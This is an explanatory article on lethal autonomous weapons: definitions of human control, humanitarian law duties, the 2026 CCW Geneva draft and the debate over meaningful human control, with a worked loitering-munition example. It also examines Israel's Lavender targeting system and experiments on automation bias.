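# Requirements for human control of lethal autonomous weapons, and the limits of company policies

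## What an autonomous weapon is and who can set rules for it

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and journalists often call such weapons "killer robots", but a drone, a missile, a ship's gun or a mine can all meet the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, gives a very similar definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and explains how the attack is triggered. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular object it hits,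 and probably will not know beforehand exactly when or where it will strike.

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator watching. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to write special rules for them. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that a CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended the talks by two years and left open whether the result will be legally binding. The dispute concerns both what a person must be able to do before and during an attack and who has the power to require it.

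### The stages of an attack

The U.S. Air Force breaks an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The phrase goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The Air Force's doctrine manual, *Targeting*, uses the six steps for targets not already planned for that day, and gives the sequence's colloquial name, the "kill chain".

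Suppose that an enemy air-defence radar, mounted on a truck, switches on during an operation. Detection happens when a sensor picks up its signal. During identification, analysts fix its position, follow its movements and work out what it is. The Air Force divides identification into levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what its operators intend to do. During selection, someone chooses the radar as a target and matches a weapon to it. Staff check that the location is accurate, that destroying the radar still serves the commander's objectives, and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) permit the strike.

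The next step is approval. The crew operating the weapon normally receives the authority to engage on missions planned in advance, but a commander may keep that authority when a target has just appeared. The crew then releases the weapon, and analysts afterwards assess the strike's effects. These steps can overlap, and the whole sequence may have to be completed within a few minutes.

### In, on and out of the loop

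The "loop" is this sequence, and the usual labels describe a person's place in it. With a human in the loop, the system may find the radar truck, identify it and propose it as a target, but it cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system runs from detection to release by itself while a person watches, and it attacks unless that person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack. The last human act was to activate the weapon, perhaps before the truck had arrived in the area.

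These definitions are close to those in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report calling for a ban. Some writers, including DiNapoli in *The End of the Loop* (2026), also use "off the loop" for "out of the loop".

The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurred. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving inside a given area as out of the loop, even though a commander can turn it on and off. The gun selects and engages targets unaided, and a person's ability to monitor it and react is poor compared with the machine's speed. Human Rights Watch similarly counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision of it is very limited.

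The Pentagon defines its own terms in Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly matches a human in the loop. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon roughly matches a human on the loop. The term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in their *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013). Other writers use the terms differently. *Warfare*, for example, applies "semi-autonomous" to weapons with a human on the loop, which can engage targets without an operator's permission.

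A single weapon can also move between categories. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. The drone was capable of more autonomy than its users allowed. Classifying a weapon therefore requires knowing how a military operates it as well as what it was built to do.

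### Drones, decision support and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but a person elsewhere controls it and may make every decision about targets and force. Such a drone is uncrewed but not autonomous in the sense used here. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate by itself or "lock on" to a target that someone has already defined.

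A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to people but does not itself release a weapon. If a program ranks a radar truck twelfth on a list and an officer orders the strike, the program is decision support, even if the officer barely glances at the entry. If someone connects the same program to a launcher so that a place on the list triggers a launch, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon.

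Homing munitions are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons because they steer themselves after launch. The Department of Defense classifies them by what the operator selected. An operator may select one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a munition that attacks only those tanks is semi-autonomous. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a munition sent to circle over a valley and hit any tank of that model is autonomous, even if it has the same seeker and warhead as the semi-autonomous one.

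A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI. A landmine that explodes under the weight of a vehicle selects its victim by a crude target profile, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon leaves them out of its directive. Ships carry close-in guns that use sensor readings to detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Machine learning allows weapons to recognise targets from patterns in data instead of a simple trigger such as pressure or a radio frequency. Depending on the design, it can also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

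### The duties that already apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, although it does not mention them by name. It places three basic duties on the people who plan, order or carry out an attack.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It forbids attacks on civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The status of a person or object can change within the hour. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front can be a lawful target during that journey. It becomes a civilian object again when it goes back to carrying vegetables, though it may look exactly the same to a sensor.

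Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the radar truck has parked beside the transformer that supplies a hospital. The commander has to weigh the military advantage of destroying the radar against the harm to civilians near the blast and the foreseeable effects of cutting the hospital's power, and the law provides no formula for doing so.

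Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change. A pilot who sees a bus pull up next to the radar has to judge whether she can wait. The ICRC holds that the law may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, rather than an autonomous weapon too fast for anyone to interrupt, if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

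With an autonomous weapon, people must make all three judgements earlier, because no one will choose the target later. The ICRC holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that opinions differ on when an attack legally starts. On the ICRC's view, a commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, across its whole area and running time, would be lawful.

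Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its member states to examine each new weapon before it is used in battle and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer might have to decide, for instance, whether retraining a drone's recognition software has changed what the drone will target. If it has, the ICRC says the state must review the weapon again. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon's directive also calls for a legal review.

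### Four kinds of rule

Rules made specifically for autonomous weapons or their software can take four forms, which differ in whom they bind, who can change them, and what happens when someone breaks them.

**Company policies and contracts.** A usage policy lists what a company allows customers to do with its product, while a contract records what the company and a particular customer have agreed. Each binds only those who accept it, so a rival supplier can offer other terms. The company can change its usage policy when it chooses, but changing a signed contract normally takes the consent of both sides. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can cut off access, end the contract or sue, provided it finds out. Buyers also set conditions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction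 requires outside AI services approved for writing the department's proprietary software to guarantee by contract that they will not share the department's data or use it to train public models.

**Internal directives.** A military directive is an instruction from the leadership to its own organisation. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Pentagon's offices, services, commands and agencies. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* as a document for government more than for the private sector. It affects companies when they want to sell the Pentagon a weapon. The leadership can replace such a directive without a vote in the legislature. The deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 text, which cancelled one from 2012, and can waive its senior-review requirements in cases of urgent military need. Just Security reports that a White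 House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the policy. The consequences of a breach are mostly internal. Senior officials can refuse to let a weapon go forward, and superiors can discipline subordinates, but outsiders can rarely enforce the directive in court.

**National statutes.** A statute can bind the armed forces, the officials who direct them and every company within the country's jurisdiction. In the United States, passing or repealing one normally requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Legislators decide the consequences of a breach, which can include fines, prosecution, a court order or a loss of funding. A defence secretary can make some changes by memorandum, but others need a statute. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. The president could create the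 command under existing law, but according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require legislation. A Senate committee had included a similar command in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law, but the draft has no binding force unless it is enacted.

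**Treaties.** A treaty binds the states that join it and affects companies mainly through the laws those states then pass. Governments can decline to join, and members can often withdraw after giving notice. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions also bind states outside the treaties that spell them out, because they are customary law as well. Each treaty sets its own amendment procedure. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) puts its specific rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers in protocols, and because it works by consensus, a single government can block a new one. When a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can demand that it stop and make reparation, apply diplomatic or economic pressure, or go to an international court if one has jurisdiction, but no standing police force compels it to obey. Individuals face trial only if their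 conduct is also a crime, such as deliberately attacking civilians.

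## The Geneva draft text: what human control has to include

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, but it does not spell out what those people must know or be able to do when a weapon picks its own targets. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, spent 2024 to 2026 trying to agree on this. On the night of 4 September 2026, its members adopted a report by consensus that contains "elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that a future treaty or weaker document could use. Reuters, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, calls the text non-binding and describes late-night bargaining over wording that the United States and Russia opposed.

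### What the elements ask of people

The elements start with a definition of the weapon. Hours before the adoption, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, stated for the record how he understood it. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers intended it for. Much like the Pentagon's directive, it covers a weapon if the people planning the attack have named only a class of object, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets themselves.

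The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) shows in detail what governments were discussing before the last round of cuts. This December 2025 draft called the human role "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the amount and timing of control could vary with the weapon and the setting.

Under that draft, commanders and operators had to understand the weapon. States were to test it, including in realistic simulations of the places where they expected to use it, and to train the operators and everyone in the responsible chain of command. They were also to reduce bias in the data and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In September 2026 the chair softened the central requirement. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records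 his explanation that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft asked only that a weapon "can be understood". A weapon with a clear manual could therefore meet the revised requirement even if nobody had read the manual.

People also had to be able to predict what the weapon would do. The draft prohibited any use in which they could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. Perfect foresight is not required because, as Singapore's delegate pointed out in September, the legal standard is based on the effects a commander can expect in advance from normal use.

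The main way to keep effects predictable is to limit the mission. The December draft named limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements, or separate attacks, that the weapon may carry out by itself. Another measure confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The weapon was also not to change its mission parameters "significantly", for example by learning in flight, without human intervention. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers worried about how much change "significantly" would allow.

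Under the provision on stopping the weapon, states were to make sure that people could deactivate it in good time "and/or" that it could destroy, switch off or neutralise itself. This wording was loose enough that a munition nobody can recall could still comply if it destroys itself when its battery runs low, although that would not protect a bus that drives into its path before then.

Finally, the draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It required a responsible chain of command to operate the weapon, a human to assess the legal obligations, and states to investigate incidents that might involve violations. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the sentence on responsibility but added that people can bear meaningful responsibility only if they have meaningful control over the weapon.

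### What governments cut or weakened

Most of these measures were still under discussion on 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep them. On 7 September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapon. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

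The loss of the four technical terms matters most for checking whether anyone has control. Engineers can measure whether a weapon behaves as expected and how often it fails. If its software is explainable, they can find out why it mistook a tractor for a tank, and if it keeps traceable records, investigators can reconstruct the strike afterwards. Some delegations did not accept the terms as agreed legal language, so on 3 September the chair tried to save the provision by clarifying them. The final report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, which partly overlaps with the lost terms, but it has no obvious replacement for traceability.

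The chair removed a paragraph that would have had states refrain from making, buying or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. In January, some observers had criticized the paragraph for letting states keep small numbers of unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, which they called a loophole.

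Accounts differ on how much the legal scope narrowed. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text refers only to international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law generally. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair, presenting the report a week later, spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway's delegate had earlier interpreted a similar phrase as including human rights law where it applies in war.

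Governments also changed the central phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the older order, "human" describes both nouns. Pakistan's delegate warned that the new order could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Israel wanted the change because it thought the older phrase suggested continuous human supervision. Britain argued that an armed force relies on many controls, only some of which a person exercises directly, and that the judgement is what must remain human.

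### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

Beyond word order, the more practical argument was over whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts selecting targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair put this question to governments in 2025. By the last week of talks, a draft sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the expected effects, that the use of the weapon will comply with the law.

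Norway objected that this made a decision before activation look sufficient. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan argued that a commander could satisfy the sentence by judging in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgements while the system operated.

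Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person cannot meaningfully intervene. Norway answered that people need not have constant control, but must be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law calls for one. This seems right for a ship's gun on an empty sea, where an incoming missile is unlikely to become a civilian object in its last few seconds. Singapore's difficulty remains when civilian aircraft share the sky, because the law may then require a fresh judgement that nobody has time to make.

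The final report requires control and human judgement and partly describes how people exercise them, but governments interpreted it differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase. After the report's adoption, Russia accepted that human control is important but added that states should decide its forms and methods themselves.

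### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Many governments and campaigners still use an older phrase, "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36, named after the weapons-review rule in Additional Protocol I, introduced it in a 2013 paper on British policy. The British government had promised that humans would always control its weapons. The group wanted to know what that control would consist of, and called for it to be meaningful and to cover each individual attack.

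In papers for the 2016 CCW talks, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the researcher Heather Roff began with two cases that they expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, with no real awareness of what is happening. The second case shows why they needed the word "meaningful", since a human is in the loop but controls very little. They proposed four elements of meaningful human control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the technology, the intended outcome and the setting; the ability of people to judge and intervene in time; and accountability.

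Article 36 insisted on human control over each individual attack because the term "attack" can be interpreted broadly. If a commander may treat everything a weapon does across a province for a week as one attack, a single legal judgement at the start covers all of it, and the commander will know very little about any particular strike.

### Tracking and tracing

The Geneva draft lists practical measures, and in their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what such measures are for. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. On this view, personally firing a weapon is neither necessary nor enough for controlling it.

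Their first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "System" here includes the operators and procedures as well as the machine. One can test for tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. If medics set up an aid post beside an enemy gun, for example, the commander has a strong reason to hold fire. The system does not track her reason if the weapon cannot recognise the aid post and nobody who can recognise it is able to stop the weapon.

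The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand its capabilities and likely effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A signature on a form does not meet this condition if the signer had no way of knowing what the weapon might do.

The theory explains what is wrong with the man who presses the button when a computer prompts him. But no weapon responds to every reason a thoughtful commander might have, and the theory's two conditions do not settle how many such failures are too many. The law of war at least supplies a minimum list of reasons, since any commander must consider whether a target is military, whether its crew is surrendering and how many civilians are nearby.

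### The Red Cross's proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to settle some of these questions in advance by ruling out the missions in which a weapon is most likely to miss an important reason. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions.

One proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, because a sensor may not detect that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police could use such weapons and that armed groups or criminals could obtain them.

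The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Unlike a lorry that an army has borrowed for a day, a tank does not become a civilian object, so a judgement made before launch is much more likely to hold when the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included a version of this restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

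These proposals go beyond existing law, which permits attacks on combatants and on civilian objects in military use. One reason for going further, given in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), is that the draft's own prohibitions largely repeated rules that states must already follow. But an army that accepted both limits could not send an autonomous weapon against infantry or a requisitioned lorry, and would have to put a person in the loop for those attacks.

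### Seven questions to ask about a weapon

The Geneva measures, the two philosophical conditions and the Red Cross's limits can be turned into questions about a particular weapon on a particular mission. Test results, records or a demonstration could settle most of these questions.

1. Does the person authorising the attack know what the weapon will treat as a target, and what it tends to confuse with one?
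2. Have tests in similar terrain, weather and traffic shown what it is likely to hit?
3. Is every permitted target military by nature, and not a person or a civilian object in temporary military use?
4. Has a person fixed the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and is the weapon unable to change them?
5. Will the facts behind the decision still hold, throughout that area, until the weapon's time runs out?
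6. If the facts change, will someone find out, with the time, authority and working equipment to stop the strike?
7. Can investigators later name the person who authorised the attack, and show that this person understood what the weapon might do?

The question about military objects comes from the Red Cross and goes beyond what governments have agreed. Answering "no" to one question does not always rule out a mission. For example, nobody can stop a ship's gun in the seconds before it hits a missile, but on an empty sea the captain can be confident that the facts will not change. She can't be confident of that in a crowded harbour, so being unable to intervene is much more serious there.

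### A loitering munition, first over 4 square kilometres and then over 400

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a major wants to destroy an enemy howitzer, a heavy gun mounted on a tracked vehicle. She sets a loitering munition to search a square of farmland, two kilometres on each side, for 20 minutes and attack a howitzer of a specified model. It has one warhead, so it can make one attack. The munition is autonomous on the chair's reading of the definition because she specified a model rather than a particular gun.

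A reconnaissance drone watches all four square kilometres throughout. It has found two combine harvesters and no occupied houses. In tests over similar farmland, the munition's software mistook one harvester in 200 for the howitzer. An operator sees the munition's video and can call off the dive until its last three seconds. After 20 minutes the munition disarms itself and lands.

The major finds nothing and tries again with a longer-range version that uses the same software. She sets a square 20 kilometres on each side and a flight time of six hours. The area is 100 times larger than before and the time 18 times longer. The square now includes a small town, a clinic and about 300 harvesters and similar machines. The reconnaissance drone can watch only a small part of the area, and hills block the operator's link in several valleys.

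| Question | 4 km², 20 minutes | 400 km², 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knows the target profile and its errors? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Tests in similar conditions? | Yes | No, not over a town |
| 3. Target military by nature? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Limits fixed by a person? | Yes | Yes, but they exclude very little |
| 5. Facts will hold? | Very probably | No |
| 6. Someone can stop the strike in time? | Yes, until the last three seconds | Not in the valleys |
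| 7. A responsible person who understood? | Yes | A name, but not the understanding |

The tests are no longer reassuring because the munition may fly past many more harvesters than it would have in the morning, even though its software is no worse. If it flies past two, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a howitzer is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. If it flies past 300 without meeting a real howitzer first, the chance is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. These figures are correct only if it scans each harvester once and its errors are independent.

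Even if the munition identifies a howitzer correctly, its attack might still be unlawful. If the enemy parks the gun beside the clinic in the fourth hour, attacking it may cause excessive harm to patients. The reconnaissance crew on the first mission would have noticed and told the operator, but quite possibly nobody would on the second mission.

A rule that only required the major to set limits would allow the second flight, because the weapon still has a fixed area, a fixed duration and a lawful type of target. She could regain control by dividing the area into small squares, surveying each one and authorising each search separately. Norway defended a cap on the number of engagements for a similar reason: a weapon that needs fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks is more likely to stay within its commander's intentions. Size is not the only factor, since most of the failed answers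 might pass again if the weapon were searching 400 square kilometres of closed desert with no civilians.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics of "meaningful human control" say it gives commanders no usable instruction. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the phrase had attracted wide support partly because governments could agree on it while meaning different things. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that US representatives called standards like this unnecessary under existing law and a possible restriction on legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

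However, the law of war already depends on open-ended words. Commanders must decide whether harm to civilians would be "excessive" and whether a precaution is "feasible", and lawyers have given those words meaning through manuals, training and cases. "Good faith" and "care" are no more precise than "control", and they describe the commander's conduct without requiring that anyone be able to stop the weapon. Governments can also make the general phrase more precise by attaching measures to it. The ICRC's delegate argued in September that the measures in the draft were all necessary, even though they set no figure for area or time and their details would vary by case. Israel, which disliked the general phrase, also wanted the measures presented as examples of tools that states might use. Following both of Israel's preferences would have made the text even vaguer.

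Even a strict list would leave some vagueness. The questions clearly distinguish the major's two flights, but competent officers could disagree over 40 square kilometres and two hours. A state that wants firmer answers would have to set numerical limits for particular weapons and settings, probably in its own military manuals, where it could revise them as it tests the weapons.

### Command instead of control

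Another objection is that "control" misdescribes how armed forces work. A general gives an objective, sets boundaries and rules of engagement, delegates, and answers for the result, but she does not control each soldier's rifle. Nobody controls an ordinary artillery shell after a crew fires it. On this view, states should ask for human command over autonomous weapons, rather than control. Britain came close to this view in September when it welcomed "control and human judgement" as a better description of how states direct their armed forces and the capabilities those forces use.

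The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed the idea in a 2023 chapter titled *Meaningful Human Command*. She borrows from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they would accept if they later cannot speak for themselves. A commander could similarly write an "advance control directive", deciding calmly beforehand what a weapon may do when events move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. The directive would record who decided what, which would help with tracing.

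Command describes some things better than control does, because it includes planning, training and discipline and places responsibility in an organisation, where most decisions about weapons are made. But a general can delegate to soldiers because they understand the purpose of an order. They can notice when the situation no longer fits the order, they must refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, and a court can try them if they do not. A loitering munition cannot exercise this judgement or be tried. Comparing it to a shell does not help much either, because a shell lands within a minute or two at a place that someone chose, which leaves little time for the facts to change.

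A machine lacks a subordinate's judgement, so a commander who delegates to one has to compensate with tight limits, continuing surveillance or a means of stopping the attack. Even if the major wrote a clear and properly authorised directive for her six-hour flight, the munition might still hit a harvester.

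## Lavender in Gaza: when a person approves each target but has little time to check

Requiring a person to approve every attack can avoid the problems of a weapon that picks targets alone, but only if that person can find out when a target is wrong. Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza has become the standard example of how hard this can be.

Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It produced names of suspected militants but could not launch weapons. Officers accepted the names, other staff chose the bombs and pilots dropped them, so a human was in the loop throughout.

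### What the officers described

The Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), on 3 April 2024. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war.

According to these officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software then looked for similar traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that such traits might include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

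People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. The total depended on the threshold, and a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army lowered it on days when targets ran short. He also said that broader definitions of a militant added police and civil defence workers to the potential targets.

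The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked only that the person was a man, often from his voice, and did this dozens of times a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

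Besides checking the name, someone also had to consider the expected harm to civilians before approving a strike. But two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. The army often bombed these men at home, after other software alerted officers that a target had entered his family's house.

### What Israel denies, and what others have confirmed

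The Israeli military rejected much of this account in a reply that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

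Some of this is compatible with the officers' accounts of what people did, since the military was describing its rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Its denial that any software predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because in a 2023 lecture the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He too said that people made the final decisions.

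In December 2024 The Washington Post published its own investigation, based on more than a dozen interviews, many of them anonymous. Three people confirmed that Lavender scored individuals. Two said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. However, the newspaper reported that vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours.

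The 20-second figure has the weakest support because it comes from one anonymous officer describing his own work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the newspaper's reporting to conclude that the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the real issue was how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. The claims about scoring and weakened checks have better support, although the two groups of anonymous sources may overlap. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

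### What 20 seconds a name would amount to

At 20 seconds per name, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 days for one person working eight hours a day. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. The table is based on the assumption that 100 of them did nothing but review names for eight hours a day.

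| Time per name | Total review time | Time for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 2.3 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 23 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 231 days |

At the reported error rate of 10%, the list would have contained roughly 3,700 wrong names. If the sample had 400 names, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,600 to 4,800, and the error rate would probably have risen whenever the army lowered the threshold. A link to Hamas is also a looser test than membership of its armed wing, so some people the staff counted as correctly identified may not have been lawful targets. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths.

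In 20 seconds, a reviewer can look at a name and a score and listen to part of a phone call. He may notice that the speaker is a woman, which the army took to mean that the machine had probably made a mistake. He can't read through the messages that produced the score, look for a second source, find out whether a man who once worked with Hamas still does, or know who will be in the house when the bomb lands.

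B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male would not have caught any of these mistakes, even if the reviewer did it perfectly.

### Experiments on automation bias

The officers' accounts suggest automation bias, which the Geneva draft asked states to reduce. But the accounts could also reflect army policy, since the officers said they were supposed to treat Lavender's choice much like an order and did not have to check it independently. Experiments can separate automation bias from the effect of such a policy by letting people decide freely whether to follow a machine.

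Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

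When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. People seem to defer more readily once they have some familiarity with AI, then grow more cautious as they gain more. Changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

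In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured the mistakes directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice is wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets switch 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

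Both groups also often stuck to their own answer when the AI was right. The researchers counted this in about 45% of the rounds, though they acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. Training may reduce one kind of mistake but not the other. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets are probably not representative of the average military.

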